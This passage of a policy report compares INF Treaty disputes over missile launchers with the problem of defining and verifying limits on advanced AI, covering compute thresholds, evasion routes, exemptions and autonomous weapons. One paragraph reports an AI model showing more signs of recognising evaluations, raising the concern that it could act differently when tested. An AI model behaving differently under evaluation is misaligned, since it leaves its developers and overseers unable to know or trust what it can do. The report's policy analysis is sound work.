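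A visible difference between the launchers might not have ended the dispute. The Federation of American Scientists suggests that Putin mainly objected to missile defences in Europe, regardless of what else their launchers could fire. In 2007 he had threatened to leave the treaty over an earlier American plan to put interceptors in Poland. Ten years later, missile defence came first on the Russian Foreign Ministry's list of 11 American actions it found unacceptable. Even so, the United States would have lost little by making the launchers easier to tell apart. The Congressional Research Service thought extra steps to reassure Russia might be politically helpful even if the treaty did not require them.

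### Offers to let each other look

In Geneva in January 2019, Russia offered to demonstrate the 9M729's range if the United States showed that the Aegis Ashore launchers in Romania could not be converted to fire intermediate-range cruise missiles. The United States refused.

The United States is usually said to have refused because displaying the 9M729 could not undo years of tests that Washington considered illegal. But Russia's demand in return was also awkward. American officials had said that the launchers could not fire Tomahawks as they stood. Russia wanted proof that the launchers could not be converted to do so, a much stronger claim, and a Pentagon spokesman's description of the work involved later that year implied that conversion was possible. Offering to show only that the necessary equipment was missing would have matched what American officials had said.

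On 7 February Russia demanded that the United States destroy the launch system in Romania. The American mission to NATO replied the next day that the United States was in "full compliance" and had explained itself repeatedly, including in the treaty's joint commission, according to Radio Farda's *Russia Demands U.S. Destroy Missile-Defense System In Romania, Military Drones*. The United States was also demanding that Russia scrap hardware that Russia said was legal.

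Putin raised the subject of inspections again on 26 October 2020, more than a year after the treaty ended. The Arms Control Association's *Russia Expands Proposal for Moratorium on INF-Range Missiles* (2020) describes his offer of "mutual verification measures" at the Aegis Ashore sites and at Russian bases in Kaliningrad, a Russian territory between Poland and Lithuania. According to Liang, the inspections in Romania and Poland were meant to confirm that the launchers could not fire offensive missiles, and the inspections in Kaliningrad were meant to confirm that the 9M729 was not there.

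This was an uneven exchange. Aegis Ashore is fixed in place, so an inspection there would have covered the whole European deployment, but the 9M729 is carried on trucks, and its absence from Kaliningrad would not have shown whether it was deployed elsewhere in Russia. The offer did go further than an earlier one. *Russian Proposal to Limit (U.S.) Missiles in Europe*, an analysis by the Polish research institute PISM, notes that Russia was now prepared to include the 9M729 in a freeze on deployments, while still insisting that the missile's range was below 500 kilometres.

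Liang reports that the United States later said it was willing to discuss transparency measures, but then withdrew from its strategic talks with Russia over the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. The two governments might have been able to settle this part of their dispute, because the launchers were at two known sites and Washington had already described the parts it said they lacked. But the treaty had already ended by the time both governments showed interest.

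### The Tomahawk test of 18 August 2019

Sixteen days after the treaty ended, the United States fired a Tomahawk from San Nicolas Island, off the coast of California. The Pentagon said that the missile left a "ground mobile launcher" and hit its target after more than 500 kilometres (statement reproduced in DSIAC's *DoD Conducts Ground Launch Cruise Missile Test*, 2019). The launcher was a Mk-41. Willett reports in *US tests ground-launched missile concept previously banned under INF* that the Navy carried out the test with the Strategic Capabilities Office, a Pentagon body that looks for new uses for existing weapons.

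Putin said five days later that the violation was now "evident, and impossible to dispute", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Tests Ground-Launched Cruise Missile*. He accused the Americans of claiming that a Mk-41 on land could not launch Tomahawks. This misstates their claim, which was only about the version at Deveselu, in Romania. Reif and Bugos (2019) note in *Russia, China Criticize U.S. Missile Test* that the launcher in the test was configured differently from the Romanian one.

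The Pentagon denied that the test had any bearing on Aegis Ashore. Its spokesman, Lieutenant Colonel Robert Carver, said that the Romanian system could launch only the SM-3, and that reconfiguring it for offensive weapons would take "industrial-level construction", with major new equipment and software changes. The Associated Press' *Putin orders Russia to respond after U.S. missile test* (2019) reports this denial and also quotes Putin asking, "How would we know what they will deploy in Romania and Poland?"

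The test proved that a Mk-41 could fire a Tomahawk from land. It also made Carver's description of the work harder to accept at face value. The analyst Michael Duitsman, cited by the Federation of American Scientists, observed that the Pentagon seemed to have bolted a naval launcher to a semi-trailer. If that was enough in California, it is unclear why Deveselu would need industrial-level construction. The reason may be that the trailer had to fire only one missile under test conditions, while a working base would need a full system for planning and controlling launches. The Pentagon did not publish enough detail for outsiders to judge.

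However, the test could not show that the launchers in Romania had the missing equipment, and it could not make them illegal retroactively. Paragraph 8 applies when a launcher has held or fired a banned missile, and no Mk-41 had done so while the treaty was in force.

If the United States had carried out the same test a month earlier, under a working treaty, it would clearly have violated that treaty. Paragraph 11 could not have made the test legal, because the launcher was mobile and the Pentagon said that the results would inform future ground-launched weapons. The ban would then have covered every launcher of that type, and the only defence left for the Romanian site would have been the State Department's statement that Aegis Ashore was "not the same launcher". Because "type" was undefined, Russia could have answered that shared structural components made the two launchers the same.

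Putin also argued that a test so soon after the treaty's end proved that the United States had been working on banned weapons for a long time. The Federation of American Scientists disagrees, because the test combined an existing missile with an existing launcher, which was not difficult to do at short notice. The United States also had more time to prepare than the 16 days between the treaty's end and the test. Both countries had suspended their treaty obligations in February, and U.S. officials had announced in March that they would test a ground-launched Tomahawk in August.

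This reply clears the United States of one charge but somewhat weakens its answer to the other. If the test launcher was easy to assemble, Russia had more reason to worry about how quickly the United States could adapt the launchers already in Europe.

### Typhon and the launcher in a container

The US Army later turned the combination into a regular weapon. Its Typhon system, also called the Mid-Range Capability, puts a variant of the Mk-41 on a trailer with supporting ground equipment. The Army fired a Tomahawk from a prototype on 27 June 2023, according to the Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance's *Army successfully fires Tomahawk missiles from MRC system* (2023). Typhon would have been illegal under any reading of the treaty.

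The Mk-70, another descendant of the Mk-41, raises a harder question. It is a launcher inside a container that the US Navy can put on a ship or on land. Liang reports that the Navy took one to the Danish island of Bornholm for an exercise in September 2023 and announced in December 2024 that it would install them on many of its littoral combat ships, small warships for coastal waters. By September 2025 the United States had not fired a Tomahawk from a Mk-70, although the design allows for it.

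The table applies the treaty's rules to these launchers as if it had never ended.

| Launcher | Can it fire a Tomahawk? | Has it fired one from land? | Status under the treaty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mk-41 on a ship | Yes | No | Legal |
| Aegis Ashore | No, according to the United States | No | Legal, unless it is the same type as a launcher that has |
| Trailer used in August 2019 | Yes | Yes | Banned |
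| Typhon | Yes | Yes | Banned |
| Mk-70 on Bornholm | Yes, by design | Not by September 2025 | Disputed |

The Mk-70 is what Russia had feared at Deveselu, a launcher on land that its maker designed to be able to fire a Tomahawk, though it has no record of doing so. Had the INF Treaty still applied, the United States could not have argued, as it did about Deveselu, that the launcher lacked the equipment to fire one. It would have had to argue that the container was a naval launcher temporarily on an island, and that it was a different type from Typhon. Such containers would also have been very hard to monitor, since a crane can move one from a ship's deck to a truck.

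### Russia's moratorium and its end

After the treaty ended, Putin said Russia would build ground-launched missiles of the formerly banned ranges but promised not to deploy them in any region until American ones appeared there. NATO dismissed this in September 2019. Its spokeswoman, Oana Lungescu, said it was "not a real offer" unless Russia verifiably destroyed the 9M729. According to the United States, Russia was already breaking the promise when Putin made it, because it had four battalions of those missiles in the field.

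In December 2021 Russia proposed a stricter version as a formal agreement. Neither country would place such missiles outside its own territory, or anywhere inside it from which they could reach the other's territory. This would have kept American missiles out of Europe and Asia, but Russia could still have kept missiles on its own territory that could reach NATO's European members. The United States indicated in January 2022 that it was willing to discuss limits on these missiles, but the war in Ukraine ended the talks.

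The United States then began sending the missiles abroad. The Army took Typhon to the Philippines for exercises in April 2024 and kept the launcher there afterward, which the Russian Foreign Ministry complained about. In July 2025 troops with Typhon took part in exercises in Australia. The Army also sent its new Long-Range Hypersonic Weapon, Dark Eagle, to Australia, the weapon's first foreign deployment. The United States and Germany had announced in 2024 that American units with both weapons would go to Germany. By July 2025 the United States was reviewing that agreement, and the German defence minister, Boris Pistorius, said that Germany was interested in buying Typhon launchers.

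On 4 August 2025 the ministry announced that Russia no longer considered itself bound by the moratorium. It cited the deployments in the Philippines and Australia, the Mk-70, and the planned deployments in Germany. Millennium Post's *Russia says it no longer will abide by its self-imposed moratorium* (2025) reports that the German deployments were to begin in 2026.

Under Putin's 2019 terms, Russia had a reasonable case for ending the moratorium in Asia, where American launchers had arrived and one had remained. Its case was weaker in Europe, where the deployment in Germany was still a plan and the United States had sent the Mk-70 to Bornholm for an exercise two years before. Yet Russia acted in Europe before Asia. It had fired the Oreshnik at Ukraine nine months before it ended the moratorium, and by September 2026 it reportedly had Oreshnik units in Belarus. Firing a missile from Russian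 territory in a war may not count as deploying it in a new region, but it suggests that the moratorium was restraining Russia little by 2025.

### HIMARS under the old type rule

Russia also argued in its August 2025 statement that firing the Precision Strike Missile from HIMARS, the American truck-mounted rocket launcher, would have brought every launcher of that type under the old ban.

This is correct. Only tested range counts for a ballistic missile, so the October 2021 flight beyond 499 kilometres would have put every missile of that type in the banned range once it reached 500. Paragraph 8 would then have covered every launcher of a type that had fired one. HIMARS would have been covered if it had launched the same type of missile at any distance, even if another launcher had fired the long shot and even though the trucks mostly carry rockets of much shorter range.

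The United States would then have had to destroy its HIMARS launchers and stop making them. It could not have exported them either, because the ban on production covers items made for third parties, according to the State Department's 1988 analysis.

But while the treaty was in force, the United States avoided what the argument describes. The Army did not fly the missile beyond 499 kilometres until the treaty had ended. The rule's severity seems to have worked as the drafters intended, since one careless test would have deprived the Army of a launcher it used for many other purposes.

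Russia faced the same risk. From 2015, the State Department said that all launchers of the type used to fire the 9M729 were illegal, and in its 2017 report it appeared to suggest that this launcher was different from the Iskander's. The distinction mattered to Russia because, if the launchers had been one type and the American charge was right, paragraph 8 would have banned the Iskander launchers too, although the ballistic missiles they normally fired were legal.

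## What the treaty suggests for defining banned AI capabilities

Researchers who want international limits on artificial intelligence (AI) have looked to missile treaties for precedents. Their problem resembles that of the INF drafters, who had to define a dangerous class of technology so that each side could tell whether the other had it.

In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) reviewed nuclear agreements, including the INF Treaty, and found that the strongest verification systems for non-proliferation, arms limitation and test bans have had no known major failures. Baker thinks inspectors could adapt their methods to the specialised chips that train large AI models, provided engineers first find ways to check a chip without exposing its owner's secrets.

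*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty, written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit. The treaty is meant to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task, until this can be done safely. A coalition led by the United States and China would enforce the ban. The draft's commentary cites the INF Treaty as a precedent for letting the parties verify each other's compliance and for monitoring factory gates.

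Other writers doubt that the precedent fits. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that treaty inspectors rely on physical measurements that experts can check independently, and that AI has no equivalent. An essay from the National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP) argues that the American and Chinese AI plans of July 2025 both make a "category error" by treating AI as a class of weapons that governments can count and cap, when it is a general-purpose capability.

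These works draw on the INF Treaty mainly for its inspections. The comparisons below with its rules on range, types, launchers and exemptions are this report's own inferences from the treaty's history.

### Where existing rules draw the line

Most numerical limits on AI apply to training, which adjusts the internal numbers, called parameters, that determine what a model does. The usual unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, a single step of arithmetic. A limit of 10²⁴ operations is a 1 followed by 24 zeros. The table shows the two laws as legislators passed them.

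| Rule | What it measures | Line | What happens above the line |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act (2024) | All the computation used to train a model | 10²⁵ operations | The law presumes that the model is highly capable and adds safety duties |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | Training plus later fine-tuning | 10²⁶ operations | The developer must publish safety information and report serious incidents |
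| Scher and colleagues' draft | One training run | 10²² operations | Inspectors must approve the run |
| Scher and colleagues' draft | One run of further training on an existing model | 10²³ operations | Ban |
| Scher and colleagues' draft | One training run | 10²⁴ operations | Ban |
| Anthropic's safety policy | How much AI speeds up AI progress | A doubling of the pace | The company applies its own policy |

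Only the draft agreement bans anything. Under the EU law, a developer can argue that a model above the threshold is less dangerous than presumed, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. The INF Treaty similarly counted each missile canister as a missile unless its owner proved otherwise.

The draft also defines superintelligence directly, as an AI that could "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". No inspector could safely test for that, so the draft presumes that anyone who trains a model beyond the draft's numerical limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. In practice, the ban therefore relies on those limits.

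Company safety policies instead describe a worrying ability, such as speeding up AI research, and commit the company to precautions once its models have it. The company usually decides for itself whether that has happened.

### Computing power as a substitute for capability

Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit what a model can do. They chose to limit computing power instead because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it, and anyone with access to the chips can estimate how much arithmetic the chips have done.

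They also argue that numerical caps prevent disputes over the meaning of words, and cite the 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. The INF Treaty's history supports this only in part. Its 500-kilometre limit was clear, but the two governments argued about which flights counted and whether two missiles were of the same type. An AI agreement could lead to similar arguments about which operations count and where one training run ends and the next begins.

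The draft handles one of these questions better than the INF Treaty handled its "standard design mode" for cruise missiles. Developers often train models with faster, less precise arithmetic, which might have given them a way to report fewer operations. The draft prevents this by counting the actual number or the equivalent number at a standard precision, whichever is higher.

A bigger difficulty is that developers keep finding ways to get more out of the same computation. According to an estimate that Scher and colleagues use, the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third every year. Over four years, the amount needed to match a model that now takes 10²⁴ operations would fall to:

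10²⁴ ÷ 3⁴ ≈ 1.2 × 10²²

That is barely above the draft's line for monitoring. By the draft's figures, 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips could do that much training in about nine days. A set that size cost around $500,000 in 2025, and the draft would let its owner keep it outside the monitored data centres. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, by itself cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven.

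A kilometre is a fixed measure, but the same amount of training computation produces more capable AI over time. A comparable change in missiles would let one that flew 480 kilometres one year fly 1,440 the next on the same fuel. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, therefore defends monitoring training computation in the near term, but not as "a permanent proxy". Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, reaches a similar view and adds that even a cap on computing power below what developers commonly use would not pause AI development, because data and algorithms would keep improving.

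Range was an imperfect measure too. The same missile flies farther with a lighter warhead, and better guidance made a 499-kilometre missile much more useful than it would have been in 1987. But these changes were small or slow enough that the 500-kilometre limit kept most of its meaning for three decades. At the rate Scher and colleagues assume, a limit on computation would lose most of its meaning in three or four years.

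The draft deals with this by restricting research that would make training more efficient and by making its thresholds adjustable. The INF Treaty never restricted research on missile design, and its parties would have needed to ratify an amendment to change its limits. Under the draft, the head of a technical body could lower a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both approved it.

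Baker's history of nuclear inspections suggests that being able to adjust an agreement matters. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that civilian nuclear material does not go into weapons, could adopt some new inspection methods by majority vote. Changes that national legislatures had to ratify took years longer and still apply in fewer countries. But a government might hesitate to sign an agreement whose central number could change later. Requiring both governments to approve a change protects each from an unwelcome cut to that number, but it also lets either one block a cut that the technology has made necessary.

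### Observed and expected capability

The INF Treaty judged a ballistic missile by how far it had flown and a cruise missile by how far it could fly. Two statements by Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, illustrate a similar choice that AI developers now face.

On 9 November 2026 Anthropic published a technical report on its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic said in the report that it did not consider the model to have met its threshold for AI-accelerated research, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day Anthropic told investors in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, sees no contradiction, because the report is about a single model and the filing is about where the company expects its research to go.

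A rule like the one for ballistic missiles would have supported only the first statement. The second is like banning a missile that is still being designed, which goes further than even the cruise missile rule, since that rule applied only to missiles that had been built.

A company deciding on its own precautions can reasonably act on expectations. A treaty party would find it much harder to hold a rival to a rule based on expectations, because it would have to prove what the rival's engineers believed. The INF drafters relied on tests for this reason.

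But waiting for a demonstration is riskier with AI than it was with missiles. After a first test flight, a country needs years to build and deploy a force, which gives its rivals time to respond. A model is ready to use soon after training ends, and its owner can copy it at once. Daley writes that a system that detects a banned training run only after someone has trained and copied the model provides "information, not a warning".

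AI tests are also harder for outsiders to observe than missile flights, because a developer can test a model inside its own data centre, where a satellite would detect nothing unusual.

Even when a developer reports test results honestly, they may understate what a model can do. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its GPT-6.2 Astra model showed more signs of recognising that it was being evaluated. A model that can recognise a test might behave differently in one, and then even its developer would not know what it could do, although the finding does not prove that Astra performed below its ability. A missile's owner who kept test flights short still knew how much fuel was left, and so roughly how much farther the missile could fly.

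Capability tests have the same weakness as a cruise missile's flight record. A model that passes a test of a dangerous ability has that ability, but a model that fails may still have it. The tests are therefore more useful for triggering a restriction than for lifting one.

The dispute over Aegis Ashore suggests another reason to look beyond test records, since a clean record did not reassure Russia. A government would have similar worries about a rival's model that had passed every agreed test but could become dangerous with a few weeks of further training.

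### Ways around a limit on training

A limit on training would still allow other ways of making an AI system more capable, much as the INF Treaty allowed ships and aircraft to carry missiles of the banned ranges.

One such route is distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on a large model's answers. The small model can acquire much of the large one's skill with a fraction of the computation. The draft defines a training run as a process that adjusts a model's parameters, so the computation used to produce the answers would apparently not count. However, distillation mostly spreads existing abilities, so it would weaken an agreement meant to keep most people from obtaining a skill more than one meant to stop the most advanced models from improving.

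A developer can also give a model more computing power when it runs, without changing the model itself. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, benefit greatly from this. Daley warns that the extra computing power can add new capabilities without a new training run.

Scher and colleagues knew about this route and left it mostly unrestricted. They wrote that controls on running models would be more invasive, and judged in August 2025 that running existing models did not obviously seem able to advance the creation of superintelligence. This is a scope exclusion, like the INF Treaty's exclusion of naval missiles. But it depends on a judgment about the models of 2025, which Anthropic's announcement suggests may not hold for long, whereas the naval exclusion did not depend on an assumption that could become outdated so quickly.

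Third, a developer could divide the work among, say, 200 specialised models, each trained with 9 × 10²¹ operations. The total would be 1.8 × 10²⁴ operations, well over the draft's ban, but each training run would be below the monitoring threshold. Such a team might not match one large model, and for many tasks it probably could not.

Splitting the further training of an old model into separate runs looks more promising for an evader. A hundred successive runs of 9 × 10²¹ operations would add up to nine times the draft's limit for existing models. The draft's definition does not settle whether they would count as a single process. The two laws address this more directly by adding up the computation that goes into a model. A drafter could easily copy that method, so this is a gap in the wording and not a deliberate exclusion.

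A developer could also spread one large run over many sites. Daley treats this as an accounting problem, because inspectors would have to show that computers in different firms or countries were working on the same model. The draft counts chips as one cluster if a fast connection links them or if they work together on the same task, and it restricts research into training methods that would work outside monitored sites.

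A limit on training still has some value despite these routes. Similarly, the missile ban had value because ships and aircraft could not fully replace the SS-20. The value of a training limit depends on how much worse the alternatives are, and there is far less evidence about this for AI than there was for missiles.

### Exemptions for research, medicine and defence

AI agreements would need exemptions, because medicine, industry and the armed forces use the same chips and methods. The dispute over the Hera target missile shows how an exemption can go wrong when it depends partly on the purpose of the exempted item.

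The draft agreement would let its technical body approve exceptions for safety tests, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other uses that its director considers safe. Some of these uses could exceed the limit of 10²⁴ operations under supervision. For ordinary training runs above 10²² operations, an American and a Chinese inspector would both have to give written approval at the site before training began.

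Russia could object to Hera only after the United States had launched it. Prior approval would let governments raise objections while a refusal could still make a difference. But it would also give each government a veto over the other's projects, which it could use to block a rival's medical model for commercial reasons while claiming to act out of caution.

Purpose would also be hard to establish. The draft permits research on specific applications if it does not advance "general cognitive capabilities", but a model trained to understand biology well enough to design drugs might improve in other ways too. Daley uses an example from earlier work on biological weapons. The same fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or a biological agent.

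AI safety research raises a problem similar to Hera's, because researchers sometimes want a model that behaves dangerously so they can test their safeguards. But Hera carried no warhead, so it could not do the damage of the missiles it imitated, whereas a model trained to be good at cyberattacks for a safety test can carry out real ones, and a thief could use it to do so.

For military and intelligence data centres, the draft allows more automated monitoring and less physical access for foreign inspectors. Scher and colleagues admit that other countries may find this unfair. As with the INF Treaty's uninspected research sites, looser rules for secret data centres would also make it harder to check what happens in the places where a government would most likely hide a banned project. But neither military would be likely to accept the agreement without some concession of this kind.

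### Autonomous weapons

Governments have begun to define one class of AI to ban or restrict, though not the one that worries Scher and colleagues. On 21 November 2026 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed in Geneva to start work on rules for autonomous weapons. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), relaying the Guardian, reports that the convention's 128 parties decide by consensus. More than 100 states had pushed for a new law, and seven of them wanted a binding treaty negotiated within a year. The conference settled for a mandate "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may carry no legal obligations.

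Two news outlets gave accurate accounts but disagreed about whether this was progress. The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) emphasised that talks would go ahead, while JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) blamed American and Russian opposition for the lack of a treaty mandate.

The negotiators will have to decide which weapons the rules cover. A common definition, close to the Pentagon's, covers weapons that can select and attack targets without further human intervention once switched on. The table applies this definition to some familiar cases.

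| Weapon | Who selects the target? | Autonomous? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reaper drone | A crew on the ground | No |
| Geran-2 flying to fixed coordinates | The people who programmed the flight | No |
| Attack drone that circles and picks a target by itself | Software | Yes |
| Ship's defensive gun in automatic mode | Software | Yes, though navies have used such guns for decades |

The gun would probably need an exemption, as interceptors did in the INF Treaty. The drones are a harder problem, because a drone that needs an operator's approval can have the same airframe, engine and warhead as one that does not. A software update can turn the first into the second. An observer who watched both attack a truck would see no difference. Russia faced a similar problem with the software of the launchers in Romania.

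The word "intervention" could become as troublesome as "type" was in the INF Treaty. If an officer approves a list of 200 targets in a few minutes, one government may call that human intervention and another may not. More inspections would not resolve this ambiguity.

The same convention has a protocol against blinding lasers, which bans laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness. The INF drafters tried to avoid relying on the designer's purpose, but the protocol could rely on it because it covers a narrow class of weapons that most armies could do without. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2022) cites research by the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof, which found that narrow, clear bans are more likely to work and that states resist giving up weapons of proven military value. Autonomous weapons are a broad class, and armies increasingly want them.

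Lamberth and Scharre (2023) consider a total ban on military AI unworkable but think states could prohibit particular uses, if it is clear which uses are banned and the parties can verify compliance. A ban on drones that attack people without an operator's approval would be clearer than a ban on autonomy in general. Compliance would still be hard to verify, because investigators might have to examine a drone's software after an attack to learn who or what had chosen the target.

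### Counting chips instead of models

A missile is a large object that a crew can cut in half in front of inspectors, but an AI model is a file that its owner can copy in minutes. Deleting one copy does not show whether others remain. Scher and colleagues estimate that by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ operations, and had openly released many of them. The draft limits only further training and does not try to recall these models, because it would not be feasible to stop people from using them.

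The INF negotiators eliminated missiles but left the nuclear warheads alone. The draft likewise leaves existing models alone and tracks the chips, which are physical objects from a few suppliers. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors used in AI chips. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find a data centre with 10,000 H100 chips but may find it quite difficult to locate one with fewer than 100.

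The parallel is imperfect, because a warhead was of little use for a quick strike without a missile, while a dangerous model could run on chips that the agreement permits. Controlling the chips also works only if inspectors know where they are. According to Baker, the IAEA's original inspections concentrated on declared nuclear sites and missed secret facilities in several countries. Iraq ran part of its weapons programme in buildings next to those inspectors visited.

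Advanced AI also has more developers than the INF missiles had. The two governments that signed the INF Treaty owned every missile it destroyed, whereas private companies build most advanced AI. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies together employ around 5,000 technical staff, and that millions of people have at least basic technical knowledge of AI. China's absence from the INF Treaty became a serious American complaint only after decades. By contrast, Scher and colleagues expect that if only the United States and China stopped developing AI, the next closest country would catch up with them in about two years.
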